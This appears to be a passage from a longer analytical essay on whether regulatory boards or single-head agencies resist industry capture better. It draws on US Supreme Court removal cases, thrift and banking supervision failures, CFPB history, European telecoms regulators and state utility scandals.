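In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not protect the CFPB's single director from dismissal. It recognised only two exceptions to the president's power to remove officials at will, for expert boards without substantial executive power and for lower-ranking officials with limited duties. For the next six years, a board could qualify for protection when a single head could not, so lawmakers who wanted a regulator's leaders to be independent of the president had a strong legal reason to choose a board, whatever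 they thought about capture.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, by seven votes to two on that question. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the agency controls, had brought the case. The Court held that the rule applied even though this director had narrower powers than the CFPB's. It did not automatically cancel the agency's past decisions, but required the shareholders to show that the unlawful protection from removal had harmed them.

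President Trump tested the remaining exception in March 2025 by dismissing Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats at the FTC. In his letters, he did not accuse them of misconduct but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Lower courts ruled for Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* dealt with the same agency and the same legal protection.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the clause of the Constitution that gives the executive power to one president. The majority held that an official who uses some of that power must answer to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the official at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and the majority counted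 all of this as executive power. It also overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The three dissenters objected that the decision upset law and practice dating back to the first independent agency in 1887. They listed other boards whose members a president could now dismiss, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The majority formally decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning covers any agency that enforces a law against private parties, as nearly every regulator does.

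The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an accusation of mortgage fraud that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as Slaughter's case, the Court voted five to four to leave her in office for now. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve does not exercise executive power in the relevant sense and belongs to a long tradition of central banks protected from political interference. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

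The Congressional Research Service describes this decision as upholding the governors' protection. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it was an interim ruling. The Court refused to suspend a lower court's order that kept Cook in her post, and the president may try again to dismiss her with proper procedure. Whether the accusation justifies dismissing her is still undecided.

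| Case | Official | Can Congress require cause for dismissal? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | FTC member | Yes | 9–0 |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | CFPB director | No | 5–4 |
| *Collins* (2021) | Housing finance director | No | 7–2 |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | FTC member | No | 6–3 |
| *Cook* (2026) | Federal Reserve governor | Yes, in an interim ruling | 5–4 |

The exception matters for capture because Federal Reserve governors also supervise banks, and they keep a protection from removal that members of other regulatory boards have probably lost. The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why influence over monetary policy should justify such different treatment. Because the majority relied on tradition, it is unclear whether Congress could give a new regulator the same status.

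### Boards whose members can be dismissed at will

The dismissals had already changed most boards before the Court ruled. Piper found that President Trump had fired or tried to fire members at 12 of the 17 full-time boards with for-cause protection. He had also fired or tried to fire 16 Democrats from 11 boards with partisan balance requirements. Over the same period, the Senate confirmed 12 new Republican members and no Democrats.

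Earlier presidents usually kept the other party represented, and the Senate often confirmed members in bipartisan pairs, including roughly 90 per cent of the Federal Election Commission's members up to 2020. Partisan balance requirements do not oblige a president to follow this custom. The nine boards that Piper found without an opposition member include the SEC, the FDIC and the FTC.

The rulings make courts unlikely to reinstate many of the dismissed members. On June 30, 2026, the day after the two rulings, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. According to Piper, several others had already dropped their lawsuits and left.

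A board without opposition members loses most of the protection that dissents provide. A member who agrees with the president and fears dismissal is unlikely to publish a dissent like the one in the gas-heater example.

Even when the president can dismiss all the members, the need to win several votes still gives some protection against capture. Presidents pay attention to only a small part of what regulators do, so a company that wants a minor exemption may have nobody in the White House to ask and would then have to persuade a majority of the board. On matters important enough to reach the president, the industry can try to influence the president instead, and the board loses nearly all its advantage over a single head.

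Supporters of presidential control would reply that this could reduce capture. A president answers to voters nationwide and can now dismiss a captured board without waiting years for its members' terms to expire. For-cause protection would have prevented that, as it once protected Humphrey. If the members had come to favor the industry and the president had not, the Court's decision would help the public.

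Barkow thinks industry is more likely to benefit from presidential control. Her evidence mainly concerns the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules. She relies on Bagley and Revesz, who argue that presidents pay particular attention to groups that can provide money, support or votes, and that the office has tended to weaken rules. Congress's auditors found that the office's reviews led to significant changes in eight of the twelve rules they examined. This is evidence of the office's influence, but it doesn't establish whose interests the changes served.

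Barkow also cites a Nixon-era episode that comes closer to capture. White House political staff promised to intervene in a workplace-safety rule in return for a large textile-industry contribution to the president's re-election campaign. The industry went to the White House instead of the agency, so the number of people running the agency would have made no difference to this approach.

Most boards were then exempt from the office's review, which gave them some protection from this kind of influence. An executive order of February 2025 largely ended the exemption. The order also covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, but not its monetary policy, so the White House has another way to influence bank rules even though the governors are protected from dismissal.

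Congress still has some ways to make a board more independent of the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or more than a simple majority for decisions. If a five-member board needed four votes to act, a president's three appointees would need support from at least one member of the other party. The president could no longer gain by leaving the opposition seats empty, because the remaining three members could not act.

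That rule would work less well against a president who wants the agency to do nothing, because such a president could leave the seats empty and let the board stop working. Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law that lets states enforce the same standards, since the president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. But the president could veto that law.

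## Evidence from banking regulators

The history of American thrift regulation comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of boards and single heads. Thrifts, also called savings institutions or savings and loans, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. The three-member Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised them until 1989, when Congress replaced it with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had a single head and lasted until 2011. Congress abolished each regulator after a wave of expensive thrift failures.

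### Thrifts under a board

The president appointed the Bank Board's members to staggered four-year terms, and no more than two could come from one party. The Bank Board therefore had most of the features that supporters of boards recommend.

Thrifts had lent for decades at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose, many ended up paying depositors more than their loans earned by 1981. The FDIC's official history, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982. Closing them then would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what the thrifts' insurance fund held. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board let most of them stay open. It had already cut their capital requirement from 5 to 3 per cent of insured deposits, and it loosened the accounting rules so that losses showed up later or not at all. An investor could start a thrift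 with $2 million and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year. The clean-up eventually cost about $160 billion.

Thrift owners gained from all this, but that alone does not prove capture. The insurance fund could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts, many officials believed the losses would disappear when interest rates fell, and elected politicians wanted less regulation in general.

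The Bank Board's weak enforcement is more suspicious. It supervised thrifts through twelve regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned. Each regional bank's president was the chief supervisor for the area, while the examiners worked for Washington and often found that their recommendations were not acted on. The Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it compromised on orders and pursued only its strongest cases. The thrifts' trade association had helped write the law on supervision, and one of its lobbyists later admitted that "we probably gave the business too much protection against unwarranted supervisory action". This is unusually direct evidence of industry influence, though it concerns Congress more than the Bank Board.

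The Bank Board had trouble keeping good examiners. In 1984 it paid examiners $24,775 on average, compared with $30,764 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. White House budget officials controlled examiners' pay, so the Bank Board could not raise it on its own. According to an FDIC chronology, the Bank Board cut its supervisory staff between 1982 and 1985, while the industry's assets grew by 56 per cent.

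The FDIC reports that the three agencies that paid better (the Comptroller, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC itself) also enforced the law more firmly than the Bank Board. The FDIC is not a neutral judge of the Bank Board, which it partly replaced. But the Comptroller is a single head, while the other two agencies have boards, so having a board does not explain why the Bank Board was weaker.

### Lincoln Savings

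Charles Keating's company bought Lincoln Savings, a California thrift, in 1984. It moved Lincoln's money out of home loans and into raw land, company shares and junk bonds. The Bank Board, under chairman Edwin Gray, adopted a limit on such investments, and Keating set out to remove it.

Keating first tried to influence who sat on the Bank Board. Late in 1986 President Reagan gave a vacant seat to Lee Henkel, an Atlanta businessman whom Keating had backed. Newspapers reported that Henkel proposed loosening the limit in a way that would have helped Lincoln. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal, and he resigned in early 1987 after reports that businesses linked to him had borrowed heavily from Lincoln. At a single-head agency, one such appointment could have been enough to remove the limit. In the history of the thrifts, this episode best supports Kavanaugh's argument that an industry has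 to win over a majority of a board to capture it.

Keating then turned to the Senate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting on Lincoln Described* (1989), Gray said four senators had summoned him to a private meeting in April 1987 and asked him to withdraw the rule, which he refused to do. The senators denied offering him a deal. A week later they and a fifth senator met the San Francisco examiners who were investigating Lincoln. Keating had contributed a total of about $1.3 million to the five senators' campaigns and causes.

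Gray later told the Senate Ethics Committee that he had thought the senators' demands were unethical from the start. He did not tell the senators so, even when they asked him whether their requests were improper (Los Angeles Times, 1990). They did not need to approach the other members because the chairman spoke for the agency.

In May 1987 the examiners recommended that the government seize Lincoln. Gray's term had only weeks to run, and he left the decision to his successor, Danny Wall. Wall had been staff director of the Senate Banking Committee, according to the American Presidency Project's *Nomination of M. Danny Wall*. He considered the examiners' evidence insufficient. The agency moved the case from San Francisco to Washington and started a new examination. The government took control of Lincoln in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put the cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion.

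In *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* (1989), FDIC chairman William Seidman gave a House committee a rough idea of how his agency would have handled Lincoln. He had asked his staff to read the March 1986 examination report, which showed Lincoln about $600 million over the limit on direct investments. They told him they would have sought an immediate order to stop its hazardous operations. By the next examination, in July 1988, the loans and investments that examiners classed as substandard or doubtful had grown from $47 million to $801 million. The FDIC's staff were judging in hindsight, which makes it easier to favor tough action. But if they were right, the FDIC's board would have acted sooner than the board that regulated Lincoln.

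The Lincoln case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The investment limit defined what the public interest required, the regulator let Lincoln keep operating after breaking it, and Keating's efforts to influence the outcome are well documented. But there is no proof that the pressure caused the delay, because Wall maintained that he was judging the evidence. The Ethics Committee's findings do not settle this, since it was judging the senators. It found substantial credible evidence of misconduct by one of them, Alan Cranston, and criticised the others less severely.

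The Bank Board refused Keating a favour while he had one ally among its three members. Under a new chairman, it then failed to act against him. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a board whose chair controls the agenda is hard to win favours from but easy to stall.

### The same industry under one director

A 1989 law moved thrift supervision from the Federal Home Loan Bank Board to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau under one director, and moved deposit insurance to the FDIC. Leadership did not change at first, because the law made the board's chairman, Danny Wall, the first OTS director without a new Senate vote. He resigned within months, amid criticism over Lincoln Savings.

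His successor, Timothy Ryan, showed that a single head could be severe. In 1992 the OTS froze the assets of a law firm that had represented Lincoln, and the firm agreed within days to pay $41 million. Fifteen years later the agency still had a single head, but it had a reputation for leniency.

IndyMac, a California thrift that specialised in mortgages requiring little proof of the borrower's income, failed in July 2008. The Treasury's inspector general estimated the loss to the deposit insurance fund at $10.7 billion, and concluded that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully until it was too late. He also found that the agency's western director, Darrel Dochow, had let IndyMac count $18 million it received in May 2008 as capital held at the end of March, which kept it in the top category for capital.

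In *Oral Statement of Darrel Dochow* (2010), Dochow told the Senate that he had been a bank examiner and regulator for more than 36 years and had joined the Home Loan Bank system in 1985. He was a senior Bank Board official in Washington when the Board took the Lincoln case away from San Francisco. His career shows that a new form of leadership may change little below the top, though one career does not prove that a whole agency kept its habits.

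Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, failed that September. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used internal emails and interviews to reconstruct how the OTS had supervised the bank. OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. The subcommittee found that the agency did not discuss enforcement action internally until 2008. The OTS relied on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems, though it kept its own records for every other thrift.

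The OTS director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent" in a May 2007 email. In July 2008 he decided on a mild, unpublished agreement with the bank and wrote to its chief executive, apologising for giving him the news by email. The OTS did not impose the agreement until September, three weeks before the bank failed.

Two of the bank's risk officers found the Office of Thrift Supervision more lenient than the Comptroller's office, which they had worked under elsewhere. Both agencies were part of the Treasury and had a single head, so the number of people at the top cannot explain the difference.

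The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the subcommittee's findings as regulatory capture. Some of the evidence supports this. In 2006, the bank persuaded examiners to downgrade a "criticism" of its lending to a "recommendation", and executives were told of the change as good news. But the investigators attributed much of the agency's inaction to its belief that a bank would correct its mistakes once someone pointed them out. That belief could reflect the cultural capture that Kwak describes, or it could have been a sincere but very costly error. The bank also hid information from the OTS. In 2005, its staff found false information in 83 per cent of the loans they reviewed from one Californian office, and no one told the OTS for two years.

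### What did not change in 1989

Several reasons for leniency remained after a single director replaced the board. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board and its successor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), each supervised one industry and had a duty to keep home loans available, so a shrinking industry threatened the agency. Before 1989, thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them, and afterwards they paid the fees that funded the OTS. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008.

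Banks and thrifts could also change their main supervisor by changing their charter, the legal form that determines who supervises them. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, became a thrift in 2007. Its previous supervisors were the Comptroller, who was scrutinising its property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve, which disliked some of its riskier mortgages. Countrywide thus left a single-head agency and a board for another single-head agency. It wanted a more accommodating supervisor and seems not to have cared whether that supervisor was run by a board or a single head.

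Fees cannot be the whole explanation either, because banks also paid for the Comptroller's office. But the OTS depended more heavily on a few large thrifts, and losing one would have hurt it badly. In 2010 Congress decided to give most of the OTS's work to the Comptroller, another single head, and the transfer took place the next year.

Neither the multi-member board nor the single head prevented extreme leniency. But there were only two failures, and the thrift industry changed a good deal between them, so we cannot tell which form would have been more lenient in the same circumstances.

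### Housing finance

Housing finance allows a comparison because it had both kinds of regulator from 1992 to 2008. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which had a single head, supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy and guarantee much of the country's mortgage debt. The five-member Federal Housing Finance Board supervised the regional Home Loan Banks, which by then had lost their power over thrifts and mainly lent to them.

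The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), the regulator with a single head, had the more powerful opponents. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac funded it, but Congress had to approve its budget each year, so the companies' allies there could punish it. In 2006 OFHEO reported that Fannie Mae's managers had used their contacts in Congress to prompt an investigation of the agency and had tried to have part of its budget withheld until it got a new director. OFHEO still exposed the company's false accounts and, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, obtained a $400 million penalty. It had much less control over the companies' capital, because Congress had set low requirements by law.

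By September 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to collapse, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them. No Home Loan Bank failed, but the Home Loan Banks had a safer business. They lent against collateral and had a strong claim on the assets of any member that failed, so their survival should not be credited to the five-member board that regulated them.

In July 2008 Congress merged two housing finance regulators into the single-head Federal Housing Finance Agency. It gave the new agency stronger powers over capital and a budget that needed no annual approval. Within six weeks the director had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Treasury was pressing for the takeover and supplying the money, so that speed may not be due to the agency having a single head. The two companies have remained under the agency's control ever since. In March 2025 its director,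 Bill Pulte, also became chairman of both companies' boards, which makes it difficult to say what capture would mean in this case.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Most comparisons of this kind are unreliable because the agencies supervise different kinds of firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a rotation between state and federal examiners. Since the mid-1990s, they have taken turns inspecting most smaller state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and from the FDIC if not. Because the calendar determines which examiner comes, a bank should be in no worse condition on average when the federal examiner arrives.

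Each inspection ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Agarwal and colleagues compared ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last inspection were in the rotation. If both examiners applied the rules alike, each would account for about half of all the changes. In the draft of April 2013, the federal shares were very different:

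| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members (FDIC) | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69 per cent of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades by raising ratings again at the next inspection. Federal and state examiners differed most in their scores for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

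Federal inspections also changed what banks did. Under a federal examiner, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the true gap in toughness may be larger than the ratings show.

Lenient states had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. These links do not prove that leniency caused the failures. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, because banks have to take some risks.

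The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have boards, and a single commissioner runs many state banking departments, but this may not explain the result because federal and state agencies differ in many other ways. States license the banks they examine, charge them for examinations, and have a stake in local jobs. The two federal agencies did not charge for these examinations. Also, examiners and their managers normally decide a small bank's rating without a vote by board members.

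Federal agencies with single heads would be a better test, but the rotation excludes them. According to American Banker, the Comptroller's office is the only examiner of national banks, so there is no second rating to compare. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a wider analysis including the Comptroller and the OTS. When they compared each bank only with itself and controlled for the date, neither agency differed significantly from the states. They drew no conclusion from this because banks choose those two supervisors.

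They did examine one feature close to the number of heads, whether a state's banking board or its commissioner controlled the department's budget. States where the legislature was involved seemed more lenient, and a banking board appeared to moderate this, but neither effect held when they considered all the explanations together.

Agarwal and colleagues' best explanation for state leniency was concern for the local economy. A typical rise in unemployment (one standard deviation) widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about half. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners were less lenient. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were also tougher, the opposite of what critics of the revolving door expect. The researchers think this reflects better examiners, whom banks also want to hire.

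That result is a reason not to treat every job in the industry as a bribe, but it concerns examiners, not agency heads. The study's interpretation of capture also changed between versions. The summary of a 2012 version, also called *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, lists capture by the industry among the partial causes, while the 2013 draft finds no support for corruption, which it defines broadly enough to include capture. A regulator that is lenient with banks to protect local jobs may be serving voters, even if badly.

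### Lobbying and enforcement

Thomas Lambert's "Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions" (2019) comes closer to measuring influence. He found that American regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against banks that did not. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse, which makes it less likely that they had merely given regulators useful information. However, banks choose whether to lobby, and the 44.7 per cent figure combines results for the federal regulators. The study supports the idea that influence exists but does not show which form of leadership reduces it.

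Meeting records have a similar limit. The Center for American Progress' *Reforming Regulation* cites a count of regulators' meetings about the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Financial institutions, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 419 of the 450 meetings, or 93 per cent. Four boards and the Comptroller wrote and adopted a common text, so the final wording does not show which of them gave way most easily.

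### The fight over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

If researchers cannot measure which form is easier to influence, the industry's preferences might offer a clue. The CFPB is the obvious case, but both sides changed their positions on its structure. Elizabeth Warren's 2007 proposal was for a "Financial Product Safety Commission", modelled on the board that regulates consumer products. The Obama administration's 2009 plan also had a five-member board, and the House passed a version that would eventually have created one. The single director came from the Senate, as part of a compromise that put the agency inside the Federal Reserve.

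Consumer groups then defended the director, while banks and their Republican allies asked for a board. Later events support Wilmarth's view that the Republicans, at least, disliked the agency's mission more than its structure. In 2016 House Republicans proposed a five-member board in their Financial CHOICE Act bill. After Donald Trump won the presidency, their 2017 version kept a single director and let the president dismiss him at will.

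The trade associations were more consistent. In 2018, when they had much less reason to fear the director, groups representing banks and credit unions still supported a bill for a five-member board. They more likely wanted stable rules than favours, because a lender pays to rebuild its systems each time the rules change, and a board with staggered terms would change them less often. If they had only wanted favours, they might have been content with the director they had. They may also have expected the next Democratic director to be harsh. Their support for the bill is good evidence that banks expected a board to be slower and steadier, but weak evidence that they expected to capture it.

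The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's conduct swung from one director to the next. Under Richard Cordray, its first director, it claimed to have won consumers about $12 billion in relief by 2017. That October it adopted a rule requiring payday lenders, who make small, very expensive short-term loans, to check whether borrowers could repay.

Mick Mulvaney took over the CFPB in November 2017. He requested no money from the Federal Reserve for his first full quarter and ran the agency on its reserves. He also dropped a lawsuit against a group of payday lenders. In April 2018 he told a bankers' conference that, as a congressman, he had not talked to lobbyists who gave him no money, though he had always talked to visiting constituents. The remark illustrates Stigler's theory, but it was about Congress and does not show that lenders bought his decisions at the CFPB.

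Kathleen Kraninger, appointed by the same president, repealed the main part of the payday rule in 2020 but brought more enforcement cases that year than Mulvaney had in 2018. Rohit Chopra, President Biden's director, obtained a $3.7 billion settlement from Wells Fargo in 2022. In January 2025 he sued Capital One, accusing it of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest.

The agency dropped that case six weeks later, after Russell Vought took over as acting director. In April 2025 he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and lawsuits held up the plan. His administration also argued that the agency could no longer lawfully draw money from the Federal Reserve. In January 2026, after a judge rejected that argument, he requested $145 million.

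These reversals mostly followed changes of president, so they may reflect each president's preferences more than lenders' preferences. A five-member board with staggered terms would probably have kept the payday rule longer after 2017, because Democratic members would still have held a majority. Such a board would have offered less protection by 2025, because the president was dismissing members of other boards.

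### Which regulator would a bank have to capture?

The law professor Lawrence Baxter argued in 2012 that the idea of capture is a poor tool for judging financial regulation. Several agencies regulate each large bank, and their interests differ. The FDIC has to pay when a bank fails, so it worries about reckless lending, while the Comptroller has an interest in expanding the national banks. The two have often clashed. Baxter thought it implausible that anyone could capture all of the agencies at once, and he thought their disagreements protected the public better than a single banking regulator would.

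Baxter added that banks are partly public bodies. Congress created the national banks during the Civil War in part to help pay for the war, and governments still rely on banks to buy their debt and carry out monetary policy. Some closeness between banks and government is therefore necessary, and it can be hard to tell which has captured the other. Baxter gives the example of a May 2012 meeting at which the heads of several large banks complained to the Federal Reserve about proposed rules. The meeting looked like capture, although a long-standing rule allowed the officials only to listen.

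Overlapping regulators protect the public only if each can act alone. Suppose a bank has three possible supervisors, each with a 20 per cent chance of being lenient toward it. If each can punish the bank independently, the bank escapes only if all three are lenient, and the chance of that is 0.8 per cent. If the bank can choose one of the three as its only supervisor, the chance that it finds a lenient one is 48.8 per cent.

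Baxter considered it unproven that American agencies compete for banks by relaxing their standards, as some feared. Agarwal and colleagues have since found that states with softer examiners attracted more new banks, although this does not show that the states were soft in order to attract them. They also found that banks got better ratings after state and federal examiners stopped inspecting them together and began to take turns, so taking turns had weakened the stricter supervisor's influence.

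Baxter's objection is also weaker for a particular case than for the industry as a whole. We can ask whether the OTS shielded Washington Mutual even if we may not be able to say whether "banking regulation" is captured. The FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits, wanted to send in more examiners, but an agreement between the agencies let the OTS resist its requests. The agencies rewrote that agreement in 2010, two years after the bank failed.

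## Evidence from telecoms, energy and other agencies

Bergman and Fredén, a Swedish economist and a political scientist, studied telecoms regulators in 33 European countries, many more regulators than the history of thrifts allows us to compare. They compared how widely people used broadband under regulators with a single decision-maker and under those run by a group.

### Broadband in 33 countries

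The study relies on a difference between the mobile and fixed broadband markets, which the same agency often regulates. Mobile operators are in similar positions. Each has a network and would like cheap radio spectrum, few duties to cover remote areas and no new rivals. In fixed broadband, one company, usually the former state monopoly, owns most of the lines into people's homes, and its competitors need to rent them. A decision that pleases the owner tends to hurt the competitors.

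Bergman and Fredén found that mobile broadband did better where one person made the decisions, while fixed broadband did about as well under a board as under a single head. Lund University's *Collegiality and Efficiency*, a short summary of the study, says the best form depends on market structure.

Their tentative explanation is that a single head is harder to capture. In fixed broadband, a regulator who favours one company will soon hear from its competitors, who have lawyers and data. Mobile operators that want the same thing have no reason to complain when they get it, and their customers are too scattered to object, so any resistance has to come from inside the agency. Levitin's argument about blame could explain why one person resists better than five, but the study does not measure blame.

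The number of broadband subscriptions is also an indirect measure of capture. A captured regulator might protect operators from competition, which would keep prices high and subscriptions low. But it might also sell them public spectrum for too little, and subscriptions would rise if they used the savings to build networks faster.

Faster decisions by single heads could produce the same pattern without any capture. A mobile network cannot open until the state assigns it spectrum, so a regulator who decides quickly can bring mobile broadband forward by a year or more. Much of fixed broadband ran over existing telephone lines. If single heads are faster, they should have a clear advantage in mobile and a smaller one in fixed, which is roughly what Bergman and Fredén found.

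Comparing two markets rules out some other explanations. If rich countries preferred single heads and also bought more broadband of every kind, single heads would appear to do better in both markets. But national differences that affect only mobile use could still distort the result. Finland, where a director-general runs the regulator, has long been among Europe's heaviest users of mobile data, partly because many Finns use it instead of a fixed line, while France and Italy have boards. A few countries like these can shift the result in a sample of 33.

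The small sample also makes the finding for fixed broadband hard to interpret. With 33 countries, a simple correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant on the usual test. If single heads did help fixed broadband, with a true correlation of 0.25, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about seven times in ten. The study therefore supports the link between single heads and more mobile broadband better than it supports the claim that boards do equally well in fixed broadband.

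In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on how the design of regulators affects their work. They point out that researchers who study central banks have an easier task because inflation is a clear result to measure. They list a board as one of five formal features that can make an agency independent, and report that many people consider an agency's own source of funds the most important. Some fear that relying on industry fees makes capture more likely, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way. They concluded that structure matters but does not fully determine how well a regulator performs.

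*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, found that agencies with more formal independence did better work, but those with more formal accountability to politicians did not. A law can give that independence to a single head or a board, so the result fits Barkow's view that other protections matter more than the number of people at the top.

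### Two state utility boards

Case histories can trace how an industry used its influence, which national averages cannot, but most are about failures. Suppose a country has 50 boards and five single-head agencies, and industries have captured a tenth of each. Someone collecting scandals would find about ten captured boards for every captured single head, even though both forms are equally prone to capture. American states regulate electricity companies through boards, so scandals in that field nearly always involve boards. The cases show how a company can get around a board, but not how often this happens or whether a single head would have resisted.

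Ohio's utilities board has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no party may hold more than three seats. In 2021 the electricity company FirstEnergy admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that in January 2019 it had paid $4.3 million to a firm belonging to Sam Randazzo, whom the governor chose to chair the board a few weeks later. It also admitted that the payment was for official acts in its favour, and agreed to a $230 million penalty. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, and died in 2024 before either case came to trial.

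FirstEnergy paid only the board's chair, Randazzo, although the argument for boards implies that it would have needed the support of three members. In November 2019 the board excused the company from a 2024 rate review that its executives had expected to reduce its income. In a text message that prosecutors later published, FirstEnergy's chief executive wrote that Randazzo would get another matter done but could not ignore procedure altogether. He added that Randazzo had already overruled the staff and other members on several questions, and that people at the agency were asking whether Randazzo worked there or for FirstEnergy.

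Randazzo had one vote, so his colleagues could have stopped him. Prosecutors did not accuse FirstEnergy of paying these colleagues, who may have deferred to him because he ran the agency's staff or because he had spent decades in energy law. Smith warned that members would defer to an industry's expert. The colleagues' unease did not expose the payment either. Federal agents discovered it while investigating the roughly $60 million that FirstEnergy had given to a group serving the speaker of the Ohio House, in return for a law that made customers subsidise two nuclear plants.

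Arizona voters elect the five members of the state's utilities board, and companies can legally spend money on the campaigns. In 2014, political groups that did not reveal their donors spent heavily to help two Republicans win seats. For years the state's largest electricity company, Arizona Public Service, would not say whether it had funded these groups. Its parent company openly spent about $4 million on the 2016 election, when the other three seats were up. Staggered terms did little to protect the board because two consecutive elections covered every seat.

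In August 2017 the board voted four to one to raise the company's rates. Robert Burns, a Republican, dissented. He had issued subpoenas to the company to find out about the 2014 money, but his colleagues would not support him and he had to go to court. After the 2018 election he became chair. In March 2019 the company disclosed that its parent had given more than $10 million to political groups in 2014.

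The higher rates do not prove capture, since the company's costs had also risen and several consumer and business groups had accepted the settlement that set the rates. But the case offers some of the best evidence for the value of a dissenting member. Burns lost the vote but still got the information released, though it took more than two years. A single regulator who had won office with the company's help would have had little reason to look for it. The Arizona Supreme Court later held that one member can issue such subpoenas without the majority's consent, a power that most minority members on federal boards lack.

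Scott Hempling, who has advised many utility regulators, would call Ohio a case of corruption, not capture. In *Regulatory Capture* (Hempling, 2014), he reserves "capture" for regulators who are constantly open to persuasion because of who is speaking, regardless of the argument's merits. One state's regulators told him they would lose their jobs if they even considered replacing a poorly performing utility with a competitor. Yet he writes that such boards routinely approve a change of ownership when the utility itself proposes one.

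Hempling thinks utilities gain much of their influence by deciding what the regulator works on. A company applies for what it wants, and the law often gives the agency a deadline to reply. The agency's own projects have no deadline, so it puts them off. The application also shapes how people see the question. Hempling cites an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. On average, those who saw 10 guessed 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 guessed 45.

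If five members start from the same application, it can bias all their estimates in the same direction, as a slanted staff memorandum would. Hempling draws on long experience and on examples from states he does not name, so readers cannot check how common the problem is. His account suggests that a utility board needs its own priorities and capable staff more than extra members.

### Britain replaces its directors general

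Britain is unusual because it replaced single heads with boards in several industries within a few years. When it privatised its utilities in the 1980s and 1990s, it gave each industry a director general who made the regulator's decisions. The Utilities Act 2000 replaced the director general for gas and electricity with a board, the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, whose office is called Ofgem. Boards took over the regulation of telecoms in 2003, railways in 2004 and water in 2006.

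British ministers mainly wanted regulation to depend less on one person's judgment and to be more consistent when that person left. They were not responding to a capture scandal. Smith had rated single regulators as more predictable than boards, but the British experience led many people to the opposite view.

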